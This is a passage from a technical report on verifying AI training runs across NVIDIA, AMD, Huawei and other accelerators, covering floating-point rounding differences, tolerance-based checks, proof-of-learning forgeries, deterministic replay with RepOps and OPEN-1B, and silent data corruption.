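No standard settles these choices. IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, leaves the details of long sums to the implementer, as *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) notes. The Open Compute Project, an industry body, has standardised several short number formats, but not the arithmetic that chips perform on them. Complying fully with IEEE 754 would require extra circuitry to round after every operation, and Khattak and Mikaitis suggest that manufacturers may not find this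 worthwhile for AI, which tolerates small errors. Programmers who need bit-identical results must therefore make one chip imitate the other's rounding or arrange the sums so that no rounding occurs.

### Fused operations and extreme values

Outside the matrix units, many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add. It rounds once, whereas a separate multiplication and addition round twice. For example, suppose a chip computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 with three significant decimal digits. The exact product is 1.0201. Separate operations round it to 1.02 and give 0, but the fused operation keeps the full product until the end and gives 0.0001. Compilers often fuse the two operations automatically to save time, so the programmer may never have chosen between them.

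Accelerators also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. Below a certain size, numbers are called subnormal, and a floating-point format can represent them only with fewer significant digits. In FP16 they lie below 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006, and small gradients can easily fall in this range. With 16-bit inputs, the matrix units of the MI250 replace subnormal numbers with zero, whereas those of its predecessor, the MI100, and its successor, the MI300X, keep them. Multiplying 2⁻²⁴ by 1 in FP16 therefore gives 0 on the MI250 and 2⁻²⁴ on the other two. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's tensor cores don't restore the product of a subnormal number to standard form before adding it, so small terms in the same sum are more easily lost.

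At the other extreme, a product may be too large for FP32. When Khattak and colleagues had the MI100 add two huge bfloat16 products that cancelled, it returned 0. The MI250 and MI300X turned such products into plus and minus infinity, whose sum is undefined, and returned NaN ("not a number"). This is much more serious than a rounding difference, because a NaN usually spreads to everything computed from it. But Wen and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common operation, appeared to replace NaNs on AMD hardware with values interpolated from nearby data, which could hide the original problem.

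### Libraries, compilers and random numbers

Vendors' numerical libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS and AMD's rocBLAS, contain many routines for matrix multiplication. cuBLAS selects one based on the dimensions of the matrices, using rules that NVIDIA doesn't publish. Tools called autotuners time several versions of a routine on the machine in use and keep the fastest. Either method can change the order of addition without any change to the training code. Even a driver update can change the bits of the result, because the driver compiles some programs to their final machine code when it loads them.

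Functions such as exponentials and remainders also vary, because chips normally build them from simpler operations and each vendor supplies its own approximations. In *Testing GPU Numerics*, Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024) rounded 1.5955 × 10⁻¹²⁵ up to the next whole number on an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU. The AMD GPU gave the correct answer, 1, and the NVIDIA GPU gave 0. The program then divided by this result, so it ended with an ordinary number on AMD and infinity on NVIDIA.

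Training programs also need random numbers, for example to shuffle the data or to switch off randomly chosen parts of the model during a step, a technique called dropout. Two libraries that start from the same seed may use different generators or distribute the numbers among threads in a different order. The two machines will then switch off different parts of the model, so their results would differ even if they rounded identically. This difference is among the easier ones to remove, because a generator that uses only integer arithmetic can give the same bits on every chip if the parties agree on how to assign its numbers.

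Sometimes the cause is a bug on one platform. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, described one in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A fault in Google's compiler, which occurred only on TPUs, sometimes made an operation that selects the most likely next words return completely wrong results. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It affected models in use rather than in training, but training code passes through the same compiler.

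### Sums across many chips

A large run spreads each training step over many chips. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and computes gradients from its own share of the batch, and the chips then sum their gradients. Developers also split individual matrix multiplications, or a long text, among several chips. Most of these methods break a sum into subtotals, so changing the number of chips changes the order in which numbers are added.

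The software that combines the subtotals adds more variation. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, selects a method based on the amount of data, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. Training frameworks also group gradients into buckets before sending them, and the grouping may change with the number of GPUs. A verifier with eight chips therefore can't simply repeat a step that the trainer ran on a thousand. It has to reproduce the trainer's subtotals and the order in which the trainer combined them, or use a method of addition whose result doesn't depend on order.

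### Formats that only one side supports

If one chip lacks a number format that the other uses, the verifier has to convert the data or emulate the format in software. Formats with similar names can also be incompatible. AMD's MI300X and NVIDIA's H100 both offer an 8-bit format called E4M3, named for its four exponent bits and three fraction bits, but they encode it differently. The largest number it can represent is 240 on the MI300X and 448 on the H100, and the same eight bits generally stand for a number half as large on the AMD chip.

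Newer chips have more number formats in common. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and AMD's MI350X both support MXFP4, an Open Compute Project format that stores numbers in 4 bits and gives each block of 32 a common scale. Blackwell also supports NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, which uses a different kind of scale.

Huawei's 910-series Ascend chips have no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. For the Ascend 950, due in 2026, the company announced support for standard 8-bit formats, MXFP4 and its own 8-bit format, HiFloat8. This format uses up to three fraction bits for numbers near 1 but only one for very large or very small numbers, so it rounds differently from the standard formats. Google's Ironwood TPU, which became generally available in late 2025, supports both 8-bit floating point and bfloat16. The parties would do best to choose a format that all their chips support natively. For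 existing hardware, bfloat16 is the obvious candidate, though it is slower than the shorter formats.

Limited support for high-precision formats can also cause problems. Wen and colleagues found that most operations on the Ascend 910B could not handle 64-bit floating-point numbers. Some stopped with an error, but others silently converted the data to a shorter format. Silent conversion is worse for a cross-vendor check because the step finishes and the verifier sees a mismatch with no error to explain it.

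### How often do platforms disagree?

Wen and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons. They collected about 4,000 real models and generated 100,000 test models by joining random pieces of them and altering some of the operations. They ran each test model in PyTorch on an NVIDIA H200, an AMD MI300X, an Intel Max 1100, a Huawei Ascend 910B and an Apple Mac with an M4 Pro chip. All five platforms received the same random inputs, and 87,840 of the test models ran on all five. Two outputs a and b counted as equal if |a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|, so an output of 1 could differ by up to 0.0006.

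| Platform | Models whose output differed from NVIDIA's |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 14.1% |

These figures leave out ordinary rounding differences, which mostly fall within the allowed margin, so a bit-for-bit comparison would have found many more differences. The larger discrepancies that Wen and colleagues examined often came from faulty software. They found 13 PyTorch operations on the Ascend that returned wrong values, data types or dimensions, most of them in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients. The Ascend also lacked hardware support for 81 of the 488 operations that the NVIDIA chip accelerated, including a fused version of Adam, the most common optimizer.

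The results apply to 2025 software versions and to single chips running artificial models on random data. A training run would use far fewer operations, which the parties could test and repair in advance. Still, the study suggests that the first mismatches in a project pairing NVIDIA with Huawei will often come from bugs rather than rounding.

Zahid and colleagues had earlier looked below the level of PyTorch. They ran thousands of short, randomly generated programs on an NVIDIA V100 and an AMD MI250X at five levels of compiler optimisation, 652,600 runs in all. They counted discrepancies equal to 0.98 per cent of the runs in 64-bit arithmetic and 9.00 per cent of those in 32-bit arithmetic. Each comparison took two runs, one on each GPU, so the GPUs gave different results in about 2 per cent of the 64-bit comparisons and 18 per cent of the 32-bit ones.

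Nearly all the 32-bit discrepancies, 13,877 out of 14,188, arose under "fast math", a compiler setting that permits shortcuts in the arithmetic. With fast math on, 88 per cent of the comparisons disagreed, compared with about 0.5 per cent at the other four settings. The two compilers don't take the same shortcuts. Many of the inputs were extremely large or small, so the rates don't carry over to real training, and the experiment predates current chips and software. But its results support the simple precaution of turning fast math off on both sides.

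### One training step and two hundred

Unlike those two studies, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model. It tested a method for making two vendors' results identical and also ran ordinary vendor software for comparison. The model was Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with about 8 billion weights, trained for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and on an NVIDIA GB200. Both runs began with the same weights and optimizer values and processed the same text in the same order, 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. The matrix multiplications used the MXFP4 number format.

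The losses differed from the first step, which Rhyner and colleagues number 0. They measured the gap as a percentage of the loss on the AMD chip:

| Training text | Median difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 0.75% | 13.34% |
| The Stack v3 (program code) | 1.19% | 20.10% |

The gap could have come from software as well as from the chips' circuits. Each run used its own vendor's matrix library, and the two runs used different software for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The remaining operations followed shared definitions, including common lookup tables for some functions. The number of chips didn't contribute, because each vendor's losses were the same on one GPU as on four, in an arrangement that didn't split any sum between GPUs. The gap must therefore come from matrix multiplication,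 attention or both, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, or how much smaller the gap would be if both runs used the same attention software.

The short format probably made the gap larger. Before scaling, an MXFP4 number can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. If one chip computes 2.499 and the other 2.501, the values are rounded to 2 and 3, so a difference of 0.002 becomes a difference of 1. In another test, Rhyner and colleagues divided the model among four GPUs instead of two, and 18 times as many of its next-word predictions changed in MXFP4 as in bfloat16. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to training in longer formats.

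The difference at step 0 arose before either run had changed a weight, so it comes from a single pass through the model. From then on, the two runs had different weights, and each step combined new rounding differences with the effects of all the earlier ones. This accumulated divergence is called drift. The largest differences in the table include drift because they come from a 200-step comparison, so they don't show how far apart the chips would be after one step from a common checkpoint.

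Results can also drift when all the chips come from one vendor. Rhyner and colleagues trained the model on AMD chips alone and changed the number of GPUs, or how they shared the work, every 40 steps. With conventional rounding, the losses exactly matched those of an uninterrupted one-GPU run until the first change. They diverged at the next step and later differed by up to 4.2 per cent on the web pages and 3.0 per cent on the code. A control run that stopped and resumed at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched throughout, so saving and loading checkpoints did not cause the drift.

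Even one step can magnify a rounding difference. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so at the start of training it moves almost every weight by about the same amount, however small the gradient. If a gradient is so close to zero that rounding makes it positive on one chip and negative on the other, the two chips will move the weight a full step in opposite directions.

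A verifier that repeats individual steps can keep differences from accumulating by loading the trainer's checkpoint before each one. If it instead retrained the whole model on its own chips with ordinary vendor software, it would get a different model and could not tell from the weights alone whether the trainer had cheated.

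## Can a tolerance tell tampering from rounding?

The easiest cross-vendor check leaves each vendor's software unchanged and allows for rounding differences. The trainer and the verifier run the same step from the same checkpoint, and the verifier accepts the result if their training states differ by no more than a set tolerance. This catches large errors, such as a skipped step or the wrong data, but a saboteur who knows the tolerance can keep each change small enough to pass.

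### Distance and threshold

Let Wₜ be the trainer's weights after step t. The verifier loads Wₜ, repeats the next k steps on its own accelerator and gets W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the trainer's result if

d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. The usual choice for d is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The verifier should also compare the optimizer's running averages, because a change hidden there would reach the weights in later steps.

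The parties set δ by repeating steps on honest machines. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) required δ to be larger than any distance between honest repetitions and smaller than d_ref, the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. For a check of single steps, δ must also be well below the length of an ordinary step, which is only a small part of d_ref. Otherwise the verifier could accept a checkpoint even though the trainer had skipped the step.

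If a machine trusted for calibration has a faulty library or an implant, its error counts as normal and widens the tolerance. The parties should calibrate on several chips from separate sources, at many points in the run, and investigate unusually large distances before they raise δ.

Any choice of δ trades false alarms against missed tampering. Suppose that honest repetitions of a step differ by 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the distances follow a bell curve. A saboteur adds a change of 12.5 units in a direction unrelated to the rounding error. The two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the average distance rises to about √(10² + 12.5²) = 16. If the spread stays the same, the results are:

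| Tolerance | Honest steps rejected | Tampered steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 18 | 0.003% | 84% |

At a tolerance of 14, a thousand honest checks produce about 23 false alarms. A tolerance of 18 nearly eliminates them but lets most of the tampering through. Smaller changes are much harder to catch. A change of 5 units raises the average distance only from 10 to 11.2, and about 92 per cent of such steps pass at a tolerance of 14.

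### Why the verifier restarts at each checked step

Jia and colleagues describe a training step as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and zₜ is the noise from hardware and software. Because the verifier loads the trainer's checkpoint before each checked step, the comparison contains only the latest noise and none of the earlier differences.

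In a test on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, the largest error was about 0.001 of d_ref when training was restarted at every step. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, produced an error of 0.955 of d_ref, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have been. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the error to 0.569 of d_ref, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

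However, restarting also hides accumulated tampering, because a slightly altered checkpoint, once accepted, becomes the starting point for the next check. Suppose a chip pushes the weights 5 units in the same direction at every step. Each comparison contains only one push, but over 10,000 steps the pushes add up to 50,000 units. Rounding errors of 10 units in random directions would add up to only about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000 units. These sums are rough, since real training can dampen or magnify either kind of change, but they show how a directed change can matter even when it is smaller than the noise.

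### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues devised proof-of-learning to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check training that a developer had outsourced. The trainer saves the model's weights every k steps and records the settings, the data used and fingerprints of those data. The verifier then repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a forger, who has a finished model but no training history, would probably have to invent a few large jumps to reach it. They also argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training.

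Later work undermined this claim. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different batches of data can produce nearly the same gradient. A trainer could therefore record data that it had not used, and the repeated step would still end within the tolerance. The paper is about how a company might prove that it had removed someone's data from a model, but the finding applies to any check with a tolerance. A pass shows only that the recorded data could have produced the next checkpoint.

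Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, went further and forged whole proofs. An earlier group had published a forgery that worked only if the attacker could choose some of the verifier's settings. The new forgeries worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. Fang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the threshold, δ. Nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so the verifier cannot choose a δ that provably minimizes an attacker's room to cheat. Checking only the largest updates was another weakness, because a forger could influence which steps the verifier repeated.

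A joint training project is less exposed to some of these forgeries. A forger of a proof-of-learning invents a training history after the fact. The parties to a joint run record hashes of the code and data before training, so the trainer has little opportunity to substitute other data later. But the hashes do not protect against a chip that alters the arithmetic during a training step, because the altered checkpoint still passes if the change is within the tolerance.

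Proof-of-learning still appears in policy proposals. Baker and colleagues list this kind of re-running among their options for verifying international agreements. They would combine it with sensors, such as power meters, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing in a data centre.

### A tolerance for each operation

A verifier can leave an attacker less room to hide tampering by comparing the results of individual operations, such as a single matrix multiplication, instead of the final weights. Adam magnifies rounding differences in near-zero gradients, so a tolerance on the gradients can be much tighter than one on the weights.

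Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, built such a system for checking the output of models that run on other people's hardware. It uses two kinds of limit. The first comes from the theory of rounding. If a chip adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ one after another and gets ŝ instead of the exact sum s, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. For a sum of 4,096 numbers of size 1, the formula allows an error of about 1. Rounding errors rarely all have the same sign, so Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic version, in which γ is roughly 4u√(n − 1). This version holds with at least 99.93 per cent confidence if the errors are independent and average zero. For the same sum, it allows an error of about 0.06.

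These formulas assume that the chip rounds to the nearest number, which NVIDIA's tensor cores don't do. Ordinary training relies on tensor cores, so a cross-vendor check of it would need different formulas.

Yao and colleagues set the other limit by measurement. They ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, and recorded how much the results of each operation differed. They kept the whole distribution of differences and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. An attacker therefore can't shift every number in an output by as much as the largest honest difference, because most honest differences are much smaller. For the two language models they tested, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

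If the final outputs differ by too much, the parties divide the computation into parts and find the first part whose results exceed the limits. They repeat this until a single operation remains, which took 11 to 13 rounds when they halved the computation each time. They then test that operation against the theoretical limit or, if it passes, have a committee re-run it and vote on whether it meets the measured limit. The vote is reliable only if most of the committee is honest, which rival states may find hard to agree on.

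Yao and colleagues also tested attacks by someone who knows all the limits. They altered intermediate values in an image classifier and two language models to try to change the models' predictions. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even after the researchers tripled those limits again. With the theoretical limits, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks got past the probabilistic limit on the 8-billion-weight language model Qwen3-8B, and up to 59 per cent got past the worst-case limit on the smaller BERT-large. The measured limits raised no false alarms on a thousand honest inputs, although that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

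The experiments covered only finished models running in FP32 on four types of NVIDIA GPU, not training. Yao and colleagues suggest extending the method to training by finding the earliest step on which the parties disagree, then the operation within it. This would require limits for the gradient calculations and the optimizer, and the limits would probably have to be wider for chips from different vendors. The attacks in the experiments aimed to change one prediction immediately. Someone sabotaging a training run could instead spread a change over thousands of steps, each within the limits, and the experiments provide no evidence about that case.

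### Direction and random checks

Fang and colleagues recommend that a verifier look at the direction of the differences as well as their size. In the earlier example, a push of 5 units was hard to see beside a rounding error of 10. If the verifier averages the differences from 100 steps, rounding errors in random directions shrink to about 1 unit while a constant push stays at 5, so the push becomes easier to see.

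The test is harder to apply to chips from different vendors. Differences between honest runs on NVIDIA and AMD chips may also have a consistent direction, because the chips' matrix units round by different rules. The verifier would have to measure this bias and subtract it, and a saboteur could try to imitate it. A saboteur could also vary the direction of the tampering so that it averages out in the verifier's test, though this would make the tampering less effective.

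If the verifier picks steps at random after the trainer has committed to its results, the trainer can't limit its tampering to steps it knows will go unchecked. But random selection doesn't make each check more sensitive. Yao and colleagues give the probability of catching a cheat as the share of results checked multiplied by the probability that a check detects the cheating. If the verifier checks 5 per cent of steps and its checks miss one cheat in a thousand, it has a 4.995 per cent chance of catching a given cheat. For the 5-unit push, which passes a check 92 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent.

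A verifier could still detect persistent tampering from the number of alarms. In the example, a tolerance of 14 would produce about 81 alarms in a thousand checks if every step contained the 5-unit push, compared with 23 if none did. The verifier could notice the excess if it knew the alarm rate without tampering well. It would have little chance of detecting a saboteur who altered only a few steps.

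Tighter limits, tests of direction and random checks make sabotage harder, but none of them guarantees that a directed change will be caught. A tolerance is therefore a weak defence against a state that controls a chip's firmware and knows the limits. It is still suitable for finding broken machines, skipped work and wrong settings, and as a temporary measure while the parties develop something better.

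### The move to exact replay

Researchers who want stronger guarantees for training have tried to make the results identical, so that the tolerance is zero. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, rejected weight comparisons because of the forgeries. In their method, the trainer records some of its rounding decisions and the verifier copies them. This produced identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. A proof-of-learning that compared weights at every step would have needed more than 140 times as much storage and still had some chance of error.

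In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights using the RepOps library, so that anyone can repeat a training step and compare the result bit for bit. They avoid probabilistic checks because a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a back door. Their software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, but their list of supported hardware does not include AMD GPUs or Huawei's Ascend.

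Exact replay removes the space in which tampering can pass as rounding. It also makes every other discrepancy visible, including those from faulty hardware.

### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip sometimes gives a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how the AI company Adept ran into this problem while training large models. One run produced a NaN. When the engineers restarted it from a checkpoint on the same machines, the NaN appeared at a different step. This looked suspicious, but ordinary training is not deterministic, so they couldn't yet blame the hardware.

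They then made the run fully deterministic. The repetitions matched exactly until the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. One run had no NaN, and its only sign of error was a loss slightly different from that of the earlier runs, which nobody would have noticed without the exact comparison.

The memory's error counters showed nothing unusual. Error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it doesn't protect the circuits that do the calculations. To find the faulty machine, the engineers ran the same deterministic job on every machine until one gave a different result. This happened within 1,000 seconds, which they later found to be typical. After they replaced that machine, the run continued for weeks without a NaN. Tests that only multiplied matrices sometimes missed such faults, because training also exercises the memory, the data transfers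 and other circuits.

Agreement among many of the trainer's own machines is poor evidence that they are right, because one machine's error can spread to others. If a machine updates its copy of the weights wrongly, the copy will differ from the others, and regular checksum comparisons during the run will expose it. But if a machine computes a wrong gradient, the error enters the sum that all the machines share. Every copy of the weights is then wrong in the same way, and only repeating the work will reveal it. Adept also saw about a third of its machines agree on a checksum that differed from the rest. Its engineers concluded that a value had been corrupted while the machines were passing finished sums around a ring, and had reached every machine after that point.

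In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. It attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. That figure leaves out any errors that did not interrupt the run and went unnoticed. The parties to a long joint run should therefore expect some mismatches even if all of them are honest.

### Fault or malice?

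When a cross-vendor check fails, the parties can narrow down the cause by repeating the step on other machines. This requires deterministic software on both sides, since otherwise the repetitions would differ anyway. Each pattern has both innocent and malicious explanations:

| Result of repeating the step | Innocent cause | Malicious cause |
|---|---|---|
| The error disappears on the same machine | Intermittent fault | Implant that acts only occasionally |
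| The error recurs on one machine but not on others of the same model | Defective chip or wrong local setting | Tampering with that machine |
| The error recurs on all the trainer's machines but not on the verifier's | Compiler or library bug, or a difference in the agreed settings | Implant in the trainer's chip design, firmware or software |
| The error recurs only on the verifier's machines | Fault or bug on the verifier's side | A verifier trying to delay the run |

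The content of an error can also help show whether it was deliberate. A flipped bit in a random place looks like a fault, but an error that appears only with certain training data and always pushes the model towards the same behaviour is hard to explain by chance. However, a capable saboteur could make an implant look like a worn-out chip, and a compiler bug can also depend on the data.

The parties can return to the last verified checkpoint and take the suspect machine out of service before they know whether the error was deliberate. They should also keep the machine for examination and record the incident, because intent is hard to judge from one unexplained error. If one party's machines fail much more often than similar hardware elsewhere, or fail repeatedly on the same kind of data, sabotage becomes a more likely explanation.

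## How can one chip be made to repeat another's rounding?

Researchers have tried three ways of getting identical results from chips that round differently. The trainer can record its borderline rounding decisions for the verifier to copy, both sides can run software that does every operation in the same order, or the verifier can imitate the trainer's chip in software. Recording decisions and fixing the order both slow the main training run. Imitation doesn't slow the run, but it makes checking very slow.

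### Recording borderline decisions

When two chips disagree, the difference starts in the last few digits of a result. In their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues therefore had both sides compute each layer of the model with extra digits, in 64-bit arithmetic, and then round its outputs to FP32. They did this in both the forward and the backward pass.

This removes most differences, but some remain when results fall near the midpoint between two FP32 numbers. Suppose the machines round to whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the verifier gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the verifier to 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the verifier reads the log and also rounds to 2.

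The verifier can't copy every decision, however. If the trainer gets 2.0001, it rounds down to 2. If the verifier gets 1.9999 and also rounds down, it ends up with 1. The log therefore needs a third entry, "ignore", and the procedure is:

1. The trainer computes a value x and rounds it to the nearest FP32 number, r.
2. If |x − r| is larger than a threshold τ, the trainer logs "up" or "down". Otherwise it logs "ignore".
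3. The verifier computes its own value and rounds it to the nearest FP32 number.
4. If the log says "down" and the verifier rounded up, or the reverse, the verifier switches to the FP32 number on the other side of its value.

Srivastava and colleagues compared outputs from different GPUs and looked for the largest τ that still caught every disagreement in each type of layer. For a convolution, which adds many products, τ was 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers. For normalisation layers it was 0.499, so the trainer needed to log only values almost exactly at the midpoint.

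The method was tested by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on Shakespeare. Each entry has only three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 23 million | 117 million |
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
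| Entries that changed the verifier's rounding | About 25 | About 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The trainer and verifier got identical weights with every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. When the verifier rounded without using the log, its model diverged from the trainer's. But a complete log of ResNet-50's roughly 78,000 training steps would fill about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 100 megabytes.

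Almost all of that storage is wasted, since the verifier used only about 25 of some 456 million entries per step. When the researchers also dropped the last five binary digits of each FP32 number, the verifier needed no corrections. But coarser rounding makes borderline cases rarer without eliminating them, and a single missed case is enough to make the two runs diverge.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result. By rounding n borderline cases in different ways, it could produce up to 2ⁿ models and choose the one it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer little control, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. In their tests, the final weights differed by about 1.1 units between GPUs and by about 133 units when the order of the data changed. A verifier should also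 check that its own value lies near a midpoint before it follows a log entry. The paper's correction rule compares only the rounding directions, so without this check a trainer could push almost any output to the neighbouring FP32 number.

Using the method across vendors would be harder. Most operations on Huawei's Ascend 910B could not handle 64-bit numbers when Wen and colleagues tested it. The parties could instead compute in FP32 and round to bfloat16, but FP32 has only 16 more significant binary digits than bfloat16, while 64-bit arithmetic has 29 more than FP32. Other things being equal, the chips' rounded results would then differ about 8,000 (2¹³) times as often, and a dishonest trainer would have many more rounding decisions to exploit.

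Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, raise the more basic objection that the method assumes, without any guarantee, that the chips' errors stay within the extra digits. They preferred to prevent the differences from arising.

### Fixing the order of every operation

*Verde* introduced RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, together with a procedure for settling disputes between trainers. RepOps relies on IEEE 754, which fully specifies a single addition or multiplication, so two chips that follow the standard will get the same bits if they do the same operations in the same order.

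In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes many entries of the result at once but adds the products within each entry one at a time, from first to last. It never splits a long sum among several threads, which ordinary libraries often do for speed. Arun and colleagues credit Microsoft's 2023 open-source library RepDL as the first to control the order this way.

RepOps slows the multiplication of small matrices most, because they have too few entries to keep the GPU busy. It took about three times as long as PyTorch to multiply matrices of size 256. For large matrices it took about 35 per cent longer on an NVIDIA T4 and 60 to 70 per cent longer on an RTX 3090. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100, but nearly five times as long on the older T4.

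These tests used only NVIDIA hardware, one GPU at a time, and FP32 arithmetic. Developers normally train large models in shorter formats on matrix units, which are much faster, so the 67 per cent slowdown relative to FP32 understates how much RepOps would slow normal training. RepOps could not simply switch to those units, because their internal rounding follows no common standard.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later extended RepOps to ordinary processors and Apple's GPUs, and to training on many GPUs at once. Supporting several makers' chips required more rules than a fixed order of addition:

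- **Multiplying and adding.** RepOps always does these as two operations and rounds after each. It turns off fused instructions on processors and uses explicitly separate ones on GPUs.
- **Numbers near zero.** Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, while processors and NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them. RepOps makes every machine replace them. Donaghy and colleagues treat this as a general principle: all machines adopt the behaviour of the least capable one.
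- **Random numbers.** RepOps calculates the i-th random number directly from the seed and i, so it doesn't matter how the chip divides the work. Srivastava and colleagues had found that a PyTorch generator with the same seed gave identical numbers on five types of NVIDIA GPU only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers.
- **Averages.** To divide by 6, a processor performs a true division, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, and the last digit can differ. RepOps multiplies by the same stored value everywhere.

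A rival state's accelerator could join such a scheme if its instructions allowed the same choices. The scheme could then use only operations that every participating chip supports. If one chip had no fused operation, for example, the others would have to avoid using theirs.

### Repeating a cluster's step on one machine

Donaghy and colleagues used the extended library to train OPEN-1B on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with eight in each of six servers. They wanted a single machine to be able to repeat any step of the run, so they also had to hold constant everything that normally depends on cluster size.

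Ordinary data loaders change the order of examples when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B's loader puts text windows in one numbered sequence before assigning them to GPUs. Three random-number generators, seeded from constants of the run, choose which source supplies the next document, the order of files within each source, and the order of documents within each file. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Changing R therefore changes which GPU reads a window, but not which windows belong to each step.

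The loader uses a standard hash of each source's name because the results of Python's built-in hash function vary from one process to the next.

The gradients need a fixed order too. During most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches per step and added up their gradients. The eight GPUs in a server then combined their totals in numerical order, and the six server totals, S₀ to S₅, were added in pairs:

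((S₀ + S₁) + (S₂ + S₃)) + (S₄ + S₅).

Donaghy and colleagues replaced the routine in NVIDIA's communication library that sums numbers within a server, because the library sets the order of addition itself. When a single machine added the same gradients, its result matched the library's to about one part in 10¹¹, but not exactly. The replacement routine first moves the numbers to the GPU that will add them, then adds them in a fixed order.

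To repeat a step, the verifier's machine does each GPU's work in turn. It computes the six batches of GPU 0, then those of GPU 1, and so on through all 288 batches, and adds the gradients in the cluster's order. It needs to keep only a few partial sums, and can store them on disk until it needs them. It then applies the optimizer and hashes the result. At the speed per GPU that Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step that took the cluster 28 seconds.

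### What OPEN-1B cost

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took 27.8 days of computation. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which resumed from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. The engineers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes to confirm that each restart was exact.

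Reproducibility made the training several times slower. Donaghy and colleagues compared three versions of the software, all without hashing:

| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, mainly 8-bit integers (used for OPEN-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 |

OPEN-1B's software was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed mainly because the slow network between the servers limited PyTorch's speed, so a faster network would probably widen it. Hashing the training state after every step took another 6 seconds and cut the speed on 48 GPUs to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch without hashing. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

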